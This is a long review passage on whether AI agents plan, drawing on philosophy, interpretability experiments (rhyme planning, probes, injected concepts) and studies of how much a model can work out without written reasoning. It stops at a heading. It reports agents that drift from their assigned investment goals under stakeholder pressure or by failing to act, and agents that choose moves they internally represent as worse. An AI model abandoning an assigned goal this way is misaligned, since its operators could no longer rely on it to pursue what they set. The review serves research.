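Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, offer a proof. Suppose a user proposes a game of rock, paper, scissors and tells the chatbot to choose silently. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. If it really chose, its probabilities for the answer should already be concentrated mostly on one of the three options. If they are still spread out, it chooses only when it answers.

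They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. The second condition separates thoughts from reflexes and fixed traits. Let X_1, …, X_t be the tokens so far, State_t the model's activations and Y_t its output. Current models compute their activations from the tokens, so State_t = f(X_1, …, X_t). Someone who knows the tokens therefore learns nothing more about the output by also looking at the activations. In the notation of information theory:

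I(State_t; Y_t | X_1, …, X_t) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has the tokens would learn about the output from the state. Since it is zero, the model has no thoughts in this sense.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on how the argument defines a thought. When a child adds 47 and 38 on paper, the 1 she carries follows entirely from the digits, so it gives no new information to anyone who has them. She still gets the wrong answer if she forgets it. A representation of Friday's renewal could likewise follow entirely from the context and still determine what the agent does, so it could be a plan even if it wouldn't be a thought by this definition.

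Jahrens and Martinetz's argument from training is harder to dismiss. A model learns to predict how a text might continue, given all the people who could have written it. In a game of rock paper scissors, some of them would have picked rock and others paper, so a well-trained model spreads its probability over the options. Jahrens and Martinetz show a conversation in which ChatGPT claimed to have made a decision, but different continuations from that point gave different decisions. Fixing the random numbers used in sampling wouldn't solve the problem, because the answer could still change if the user asked "what is your choice?" instead of "what did you choose?" They propose giving each conversation its own random input and training the model to make consistent choices from it.

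More simply, an agent can write its choice in reasoning that the user doesn't see. Jahrens and Martinetz accept that this lets a model settle on one option and build on it, though the model can then decide only in words. Coding agents already work this way, so the proof doesn't prevent an agent from planning Friday's renewal. The engineer's instruction sets the aim, and the agent can write down the rest. The proof does rule out an arbitrary choice that an agent makes but never records.

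### Does every output have a cue?

In its simplest form, the prompt-bound view is that nothing an agent writes comes from detached thought, because everything it writes depends on its context, and whatever depends on the context is a response to a cue.

The second step would make human thought cued as well. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) summarises how people recall an event. A cue activates an index in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the index reactivates the patterns in the cortex that originally encoded the event. If any trigger disqualified a thought from being detached, a woman in the shower who suddenly remembers a dentist's appointment would only be reacting. Gärdenfors's definition excludes only triggers in the present situation or the recent past. The scrub-jays' choices also had causes, namely the six mornings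 when they did or did not get breakfast.

Some writers look for a deeper difference between people and machines in how they use language. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi draws on Descartes's observation that human speech is free of any particular stimulus, unlimited in range and still appropriate to the situation. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* applies the same idea to chatbots and agents, and concludes that identifiable stimuli in their surroundings control their output.

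One objection is that human speech also has causes, but too many to trace. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that complexity alone doesn't explain why people who could say anything so regularly say something appropriate. This defence works only if nothing in a speaker's brain or surroundings is sufficient to cause what she says, which is a claim about free will and much stronger than the study of planning needs.

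The same paper quotes Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so the theory couldn't predict what anyone would say. The criticism also applies to the prompt-bound view when the context is long. If an agent mentions the certificate in the middle of the database work, someone can search several hundred thousand tokens and find a passage about websites or dates that might have triggered it. Nobody would look for such a passage if the agent hadn't mentioned the certificate. The claim that agents only respond to cues is testable only if its defenders specify beforehand which text counts as a cue.

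Perrier and Bennett have a better reply. They concede that people vary too, but argue that a person remains the same person however anyone describes her, whereas an agent depends on the descriptions in its context. For planning, this is a worry about context independence, the degree to which a plan stays the same when irrelevant parts of the context change. An engineer who intends to renew a certificate on Friday will still intend to after a colleague rewords an unrelated paragraph in a report. If the same edit could make an agent drop the renewal, its plan would be bound to the prompt in a way that human plans mostly aren't. This version of the view doesn't imply that human plans are equally bound, but it needs measurements to support it, and Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question.

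### The internal view

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a detailed case that models represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The model's internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states help to cause its behaviour.
- It can reason with them in ways that ordinary psychology would recognise.
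- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as when similar colours have similar representations.
- They emerged from a process of selection, which for a model is training.

Much of their evidence comes from experiments that read or alter a model's activations. In one, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello kept track of the board.

None of the conditions requires the thing represented to be present. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a barometer, which represents a storm that hasn't arrived, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. But the needle is responding to the current pressure, so representing the future isn't enough for detachment. A model could likewise represent next Friday only in response to a present cue.

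Critics doubt that a system trained on text can represent absent things at all. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. An islander then invents a catapult and describes it over the cable. The question is whether the octopus, which has never seen anything on the islands, can represent the catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein take no position on the octopus, but reply that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about whatever lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. For example, a system with some grasp of physics can more easily predict the next word in a physics textbook.

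*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) criticises a different shortcut, the argument that a model is "just" predicting tokens and so can't have beliefs or intentions. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. A calculator is still adding even if we can fully describe its circuits. The paper treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether a system has them depends little on its internal design, and suggests attributing them to models as a matter of degree.

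A planner must also be disposed to act on what it represents, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this disposition inconclusive. They are impressed by coding agents, which divide a goal into parts, write code, run tests and change their approach when something fails. But they note that users supply the goals and that each session starts without memories. Training may also produce habits that shift with the prompt, without any settled order of priorities.

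The points about goals and memories are weaker than they look. People carry out plans for goals that their employers gave them, and the renewal would still be a plan even though the engineer asked for it. Whether a goal was supplied matters mainly for the separate question of whether agents ever choose their own goals. An agent that loads its own notes, as Claude Code does, starts with some memory of earlier sessions.

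Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because it is hard to maintain that a model is pursuing one goal if a slight rewording of the prompt changes what it does. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry the same model wrote yesterday. Or the model may have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always write what it believes.

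Neither reply helps much with long-horizon planning. An agent that exists for one session can't carry out a plan for next week, although it could leave instructions for a successor. A goal as general as pleasing the user wouldn't explain why an agent renewed a particular certificate on a particular day.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue more modestly in *How LLMs Might Think* that if models think, they probably do so only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings up France. They are responding to Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that language models don't think because a thinker must be mostly rational and models would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the rationality requirement because someone who makes a bad inference is still inferring, and inferring is thinking.

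Gottlieb and colleagues identify an association by what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell even after learning that the real cause was poison. The association fades if the person keeps smelling lutefisk without getting sick (extinction) or if the smell comes to accompany something pleasant (counterconditioning), but reasons don't weaken it. Gottlieb and colleagues compare further training on text to extinction, and training on human ratings to counterconditioning.

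If they are right, a model could think about absent things but would always need something to start its thinking. In Danón's classification, it would be closer to the honeybee than to the hook-making crow. Gottlieb and colleagues recognise that conversation is the difficult case for this account. If an agent reads that the old server will close on Thursday and moves the renewal to Wednesday, it appears to be responding to a reason without any retraining. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise argue that models revise their beliefs within a session when the context contains new evidence, even though the weights stay fixed.

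### The whole-system view

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once the model has a harness around it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build on this difference in *AI Wellbeing*, comparing the model in an agent to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the cognitive work but isn't the whole person. They write that a model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself, but an agent that keeps its observations, beliefs, desires and plans in files can do both.

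Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a written backstory and a growing file of observations. Every night it uses a language model to write a plan for the next day, based on its long-term goals and important memories, and it can revise the plan as things happen. One resident had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It met all the others, invited them, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the sentences in the file are the agent's beliefs and desires, because they have meaning, cause behaviour and combine in the ways that ordinary psychology predicts.

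This is good evidence of detachment from the present, since the agent prepared for a future party and its plan outlasted any single call to the model. It is weaker evidence about where plans come from, because the resident's initial description already included the party and the program called for a new plan every night. The agent was planning for a future need, but with a very reliable cue. Goldstein is an author of both papers, and Goldstein and Levinstein count externally supplied goals as a reason for doubt.

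Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes how an agent might supply some of its own cues. A pure language model can imitate a stable person only while stable text in the prompt makes that the most likely continuation. If someone deletes an insult from the context, the model continues as if nobody had insulted it. Buckner suggests treating the model as one component of a larger system, where it plays the role that inner speech plays in people.

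The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that young children talk to themselves partly to solve problems. A child learning to tie a shoe may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and her attention on the goal. He believed this speech gradually becomes silent and continues to help adults. Later experiments support the idea. Adults who had to repeat distracting sentences got worse at orienting themselves when the task required combining different kinds of spatial information.

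In an agent, the model can describe the situation, propose a goal and comment on the result, and other components can use each of these as input. Buckner's examples include a system that sets itself cooking goals in a simulated kitchen, and a robot that couldn't lift a block, received a message that it was too heavy, and proposed looking for a lighter one. That message was an obvious cue for the robot's new aim. A clearer case of detachment would be an agent that stopped in the middle of the migration and wrote "what else expires this month?" with nothing recent to suggest it. The agent's own question would then cue its next thought, but the question itself would still need an explanation.

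### Is a stored note only a new cue?

Natangelo objects to external memory on the grounds that "re-reading a diary every few seconds is not a sign of memory." An agent that opens a file on Friday and finds the words "renew certificate today" is responding to the file, so the cue has only moved from the engineer's message to a disk.

The usual reply is that people use diaries too, and we still say they plan. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this reply a theoretical basis in 1998 with their thesis of the extended mind, that things outside the head can be part of a mind. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises their example of Otto and Inga, who are both going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga relies on her biological memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's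 memory because it does the same job as Inga's biological memory. Some later supporters drop the comparison with the brain and argue that a tool can extend thinking by doing something the brain can't.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) lists Clark and Chalmers's main conditions for a notebook to count as part of Otto's mind: it is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically trusts what he reads. The paper applies these conditions to agents and emphasises speed. A store inside the agent's own process takes about 100 microseconds to respond, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer. The fast store can serve as the agent's working memory, and does so once the agent's loop routinely consults it. For a week-long plan, a tenth of a second makes no difference. It matters more that the agent consults the store, as Otto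 consults his notebook even though finding the right page takes him longer than that.

*The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if the model consults the files. A model that "already knows" the answer and skips the index gains nothing from having one. The food allergy example fails this condition because the system stored the fact but never looked it up.

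*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports a general criticism of extended cognition, the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake would be to infer that a notebook is part of someone's mind just because the two work closely together. A swimmer depends on water, for example, but the water isn't part of the swimmer.

We can assess the diary reply without settling that dispute. The reply shows that relying on an external store doesn't disqualify an agent from planning, since someone who writes down a dentist's appointment has still planned to go. It doesn't show that every agent with a diary is planning. Otto's notebook gives him the museum's address, but he already wants to go when he opens it. If a harness loads a file that supplies both the goal and the time to act on it, the model may contribute very little, even if we count the harness as part of the agent.

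Writing the note on Monday is better evidence of detached planning than reading it on Friday, when it serves as a cue. On Monday the agent was preparing for a need four days away, like the girl in Tulving's story who takes a spoon to bed. If the agent decides to leave the note, works out what Friday's session will need to know and arranges for something to open the file, it has done much of the planning, even if the Friday session only follows instructions.

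### Where the views lead to different expectations

The three views disagree partly about what agents can do, which is a factual question, and partly about where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, which experiments alone cannot settle.

| Question | Prompt-bound view | Internal view | Whole-system view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models represent absent or future things? | Only as a reaction to the text | Yes, and the representations steer what they write | Perhaps, but long plans can rest on written records |
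| Does an assigned goal survive long work and a changed context? | Only while the text restates it, and unrelated changes can disrupt it | Yes, within a session, if the model's dispositions are stable | Yes, if the agent stores the goal and reads it back |
| Do agents form aims outside their task? | Only if something in the text suggests one | Possibly, from knowledge in the weights | Possibly, through notes or self-directed speech |
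| Can agents break a goal into subtasks and keep to the plan? | Unreliably, since one contradictory line can derail it | Yes, if representations of later steps shape earlier ones | Yes, with written plans and feedback |
| Do the criteria for detached thought apply? | Not as they do to normal agents | Yes, to the model's activations | Yes, to the agent together with its files |

Some results would fit more than one view. For example, both the prompt-bound and whole-system views would lead us to expect an agent to forget the renewal if an experimenter deleted its notes. To distinguish the two views, the experimenter could leave the notes alone and reword unrelated parts of the context. If the agent then lost the plan, that would favour the prompt-bound view, but if it lost the plan only when the notes were deleted, that would favour the whole-system view.

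## Whether models internally represent things that are absent or still to come

The internal view is a claim about a model's activations, so deleting notes or rewording the context can't test it directly. Researchers who study models have an advantage over those who study jays and apes because they can record every activation, run the model again on exactly the same text, and change part of its internal state to see how that affects what it writes.

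### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every token, each layer produces a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) and passes it to the next layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from one of these vectors. Given a vector h, a linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b). For each possible answer, it takes a differently weighted sum of the numbers in h, then it turns the totals into probabilities. Researchers fit W and b on some examples and test the probe on others. If a probe can predict a word that the model writes eight tokens later, the vector contains information about that word. Researchers have used probes on prose, chess games and planning puzzles.

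A feature is a pattern of activation that tends to appear with one concept, such as rabbits. To find features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. They label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. In steering, they add or subtract a pattern in the activations while the model runs. In patching, they replace some activations with those from a run on a different text.

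Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead, although the task requires no planning. A vector can also contain information that the model never uses. Steering and patching are better tests than probing because they show whether changing a representation changes the output.

### The couplet, step by step

The best-known case is a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed "rabbit" with the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find that the model improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

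When researchers traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards through the model's features, they found that many of the important ones were active at the line break. The end of "grab it" activated features for the sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

Steering confirmed that the features affected what the model wrote. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". When the team suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any token other than the line break had no effect.

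Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their set of 30 million features may have missed some of the words. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes.

The word "rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model represented something absent that it was about to write. But the prompt asked for a couplet, "grab it" set the rhyme, and a carrot brings rabbits to mind. In Danón's classification this is broad causal-counterfactual recombination, in which an indirect sign is enough to prompt a thought of something absent.

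### Criteria for planning, and how often models meet them

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the couplet result into a general definition. Suppose a model is about to write the token y_n and will later write y_m. It is planning for y_m if some feature at an earlier position meets two conditions:

- Future-token encoding: the feature pushes the model towards y_m. When the researchers translate the feature directly into words, y_m is among the K most strongly favoured.
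- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of the feature from the activations changes y_n, changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and removes y_m from the output.

If a feature favours y_m but affects the output only just before the model writes y_m, the model is improvising. The researchers label a case "can't say" if steering turns the output into nonsense, or if y_m already appears in the prompt, in which case the model may just be looking back at it.

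The researchers applied the definition to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Given the same line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues examined the model's correct solutions to 60 short programming problems. They classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and the other 36 got neither label. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. As it was about to write a comma, a feature already favoured the digit 1, which the model wrote eight tokens later to indicate which element to sort by. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the digit, and the program failed its test.

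The researchers also tested the base version of the model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It did plan, but sometimes for the wrong thing. On one problem it was planning for two different formulas at once, and when the researchers suppressed a feature for the wrong one, it wrote the right one.

Maar and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is "universal". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering each towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line. Most adopted the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme often changed too. When the team steered one model from "-ing" to "-ight", "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

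In another of their tests, each model was given its own second line, without the first line or the final word, and had to complete it again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had chosen the earlier words to lead to that rhyme. A shared subject could explain part of this result, because a line about fright leads naturally to "night" even if the model isn't planning a rhyme.

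Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is close to changing the word itself, so it would change the rhyme even in a model that improvises and attends back to that word only when it needs a rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound to rhyme with.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two positions separately. A probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest models they tried from three families. But in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching there had almost no effect on what the model wrote, so these models weren't using the information. Patching at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the substituted rhyme in 63% of completions at the best layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts.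 Five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break, accounted for about 90% of the effect.

When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. These models seem to start the second line while representing little about its ending, and to retrieve the sound from the first line when they are near the end.

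So models often form an early representation that influences a later word, but evidence that they choose the preceding words to lead up to it is much rarer. All these models are weaker than those that run today's agents. Larger Qwen-3 models planned better than smaller ones, so current agents may well plan further ahead.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

A model that represents a rhyme early is still doing its task, because a couplet needs a rhyme. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can represent something its task doesn't need. Lindsey told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, he told it not to think about the word.

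Lindsey first computed a vector for each word by taking the model's activations on a prompt about that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The sentence didn't mention aquariums, so any trace of them in the activations had to come from something other than the words the model was writing.

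All the Claude models in the test, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, but in most models it was still above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models it lasted through the final layer, as if the model were about to write the word.

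*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) extends the test to a model that can see images. The model wrote a sentence saying what a picture showed, such as "This is a photo of a dog", with an instruction either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. The different object's representation was stronger under "imagine" for 95% to 99% of 150 objects, depending on the layer. With vectors derived from pictures of the objects instead of from text, the range was 85% to 93%. An unrelated third object showed no consistent difference. The model wrote the same sentence in every condition, so its wording can't account for the result.

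### The cue in the instruction

These experiments show a representation detached from the task, because copying a sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, but they don't show that it is detached from the input. The word "aquariums" is in the instruction, a short distance before the sentence, and attention heads can copy information from it at every step. By Gärdenfors's definition, the representation is cued, because its trigger is in the recent past.

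Both the "think" and "don't think" prompts contain the target word, so comparing them partly controls for its presence. Lindsey also tried prompts that only mentioned the word in passing, such as a remark that the experimenter often thinks, or doesn't often think, about aquariums. These produced much smaller differences or none. The instruction therefore has some effect beyond that of the word's presence, but all of these prompts contain the word.

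*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's activations in three conditions. Recovery was best when the text mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when it called for suppressing the concept, and far worse when it left the concept out. Much of what Lindsey measured could therefore come simply from the word being in the context.

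Leaving the word out is hard because an experimenter who asks the model to think of any animal it likes wouldn't know which vector to look for. If Jahrens and Martinetz are right about silent choices, the model might not have chosen an animal at all.

Researchers can also add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models, which often detected that something was unusual without identifying it. Three-quarters of one model's wrong guesses were "apple". Even a correct answer wouldn't show that a model can represent something absent on its own, because the experimenter supplied the concept.

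A planner must also keep absent things apart from present ones, just as Gärdenfors's monkey must not jump for a branch it only imagines. The image-reading model was bad at this. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added vectors for absent objects while it captioned real photographs. When they added the vector to the tokens that represent the picture, 87% of captions mentioned the absent object. This resembles false perception more than imagination, but a strong injection into the caption's tokens still made 42% of captions mention the object.

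### False first steps

Evidence that models represent later words mostly covers short distances, and the usual reading is that they don't plan any further. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that models do form longer plans but soon replace them. Let I be the prompt and s a complete response. In their account, a model weighs possible responses by Bayes's rule:

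P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

P(s) is the prior, the probability of the response before accounting for the prompt. P(I | s) measures how well the response fits the prompt. Text written by people differs from text a model produces, so the model's uncertainty about which responses fit is high at first, and the prior has a large influence. As the model's own writing fills the context, this uncertainty shrinks and the plan shifts towards a response that fits better. A model could therefore have a real plan early on that poorly predicts what it eventually writes.

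To test this, the researchers had two small models write long lists of guesses at the heights of random British adults. They tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, as in other studies. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the lists grew, until the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

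This fits the theory, but so does a simpler explanation. The models always chose the most probable token, and if they fell into a repeating pattern, their guesses would become predictable without any planning, like the sequence of even numbers. The researchers did no steering or patching that could rule this out.

In a second experiment, the models received 64 random numbers from a bell curve and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2. When Llama itself had generated the 64 examples, its first number averaged 9.4, as the theory predicts. Llama's results also improved clearly for true averages of 0 and 50 but got slightly worse for 30 and −30. For Qwen, the other model, no difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

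The theory is worth testing on agents because they fill their contexts with their own text. If Yan and colleagues are right, the agent's first idea of how to handle Friday's renewal might change during the database work, possibly for the better, even if Monday's message stays in the context.

### Knowing the better move and not making it

An agent can also represent the right information and fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents navigating a five-by-five grid with obstacles. The agent could see only the neighbouring squares, though its context included what it had already seen, and it had 24 steps to reach the goal. Success rates for the three models ranged from 13% to 58% of runs, and the agents often went back and forth between the same squares.

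The researchers trained a probe to read from the activations how close each possible move would bring the agent to the goal, measured by the shortest route on the map so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the agent picked a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of situations. In a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the agent wrong about 40% to 44% of the time.

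The probe is linear and can only add up weighted numbers, yet it ranked the moves correctly where an obstacle forced a detour. This suggests that the agent, rather than the probe, worked out the best move. That was in doubt because the activations contain the map and the researchers trained the probe on correct answers.

Steering gives some further support, though pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agent's choices. The researchers then measured how activations naturally change when one action is better than another. Adding those changes did shift the agent's choices. In the shop, where scores run from 0 to 1, this raised one model's average from 0.36 to 0.45.

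This weakens any argument that infers planning from representation alone. On the internal view, an agent that represents the certificate on Wednesday has met only half the requirement. If Luo and colleagues' result carries over to longer tasks, the agent could represent that it should copy the key before the old server shuts down, and still shut the server down without copying it.

### How much planning fits in one pass

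Agents usually write out their reasoning, so they don't have to plan entirely in activations. Still, the amount they can work out without writing limits how much hidden planning is possible. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures this amount as a time horizon for models that answer without writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), first, and finds that it has doubled roughly every year.

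For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes of skilled human work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. According to the post's summary, the same research group had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

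The estimate of Astra's horizon is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. A reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail them, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. Astra's abilities are also uneven. It followed chains of ten lookups without a mistake but solved only 31% of the sudokus.

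Most of the tests required a single-token answer. In some runs the researchers added a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, to the prompt. A count to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain nothing useful about the problem, so the model must have used the extra tokens for calculation.

Planning for next month may take very little work. A person could notice in under twenty minutes that Friday's renewal needs a key from a server that shuts down on Thursday. But the tests always state the problem, so they don't show whether a model would use this capacity on something nobody had just asked about.

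### Words and lines, or days

Researchers have demonstrated internal planning across words and lines. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, their probes did no better at that distance than guesses based on word frequency. In the grid, the goal is at most 24 moves away. None of these experiments shows activations that represent a need arising days later.

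Longer written reasoning doesn't seem to follow a detailed hidden plan either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes represent the final answer early, but only vaguely. Answers based on this early signal were less accurate than those the models gave directly, without reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that the ability to predict later reasoning steps drops quickly with distance.

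The methods favour short distances, because an experimenter needs a known target word and a clear way to check its effect. The architecture allows a representation to last longer, since the model can use its cached results for as long as the original tokens stay in the context.

The aquarium experiment could be adapted to an agent's working week. The experimenter would give one copy of the agent Monday's instruction about the certificate, and give another a remark that mentions certificates but contains no instruction. While both copies worked on the database, the experimenter would compare how strongly each represented certificates. A difference would show that the instruction affected the agent during unrelated work. To test whether the representation was part of a plan, the experimenter could suppress it just before the agent shuts down the old server, and see whether the agent still copied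 the key.

Under Nainani and colleagues' criteria, this case would count as "can't say" because the word "certificate" is already in the prompt. That rule makes sense for poems and short programs, but an agent's assigned goal is nearly always in its context. For agents, comparing the case with a prompt that only mentions the word would be more useful than excluding every case in which the word appears.

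## Whether an assigned goal survives long work and a changed context

An agent can represent the right move but not make it, so researchers also study goals by watching what agents do over hundreds of steps. Several studies measure goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a run. Goal persistence can also fail without drift, as when an agent stops halfway through a job without pursuing anything else. If the prompt-bound view is right, even unrelated changes in the context could make an agent drift.

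### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) simulated an investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, made the agent a portfolio manager with one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, one that served the profit goal and one that served the emissions goal.

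In some tests, the agent faced 30 quarters of pressure towards the other goal, though no message told it to change its goal. If its job was to cut emissions, stakeholders complained about poor returns and news articles praised more profitable rivals. If it gave in, it then read articles approving of its strategy.

Other tests required the agent to change course by itself. The system prompt told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch goals once it had met a condition, such as reaching a certain fund size. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. The agent then had ten quarters to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others, but it first had to check the fund's size and notice that it was time to switch.

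The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushes against the goal. Let α(t) be the agent's investment in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and θ(t) the budget available to it. The share of the budget that serves the goal is

φ = Σ α(t) / Σ θ(t)

and the score for drift through actions is

GD_actions = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In the tests with a temporary phase, the researchers also measured drift through inaction. Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal:

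GD_inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

An agent that spends all its new money on clean companies but never sells its old oil shares scores zero for actions and may score high for inaction.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, so their scores don't describe current models. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had action drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to seek profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

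Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Some of these high scores may mean that the agent concluded its employer wanted something different, not that it lost its goal. An employee who got complaints from stakeholders every quarter might conclude the same. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

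The tests with a temporary phase always used the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 simulations. Its one notable score was 0.72 for inaction, after a temporary phase of 64 quarters followed by pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models tended to drift more through inaction than through action. For example, when there was no pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

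### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

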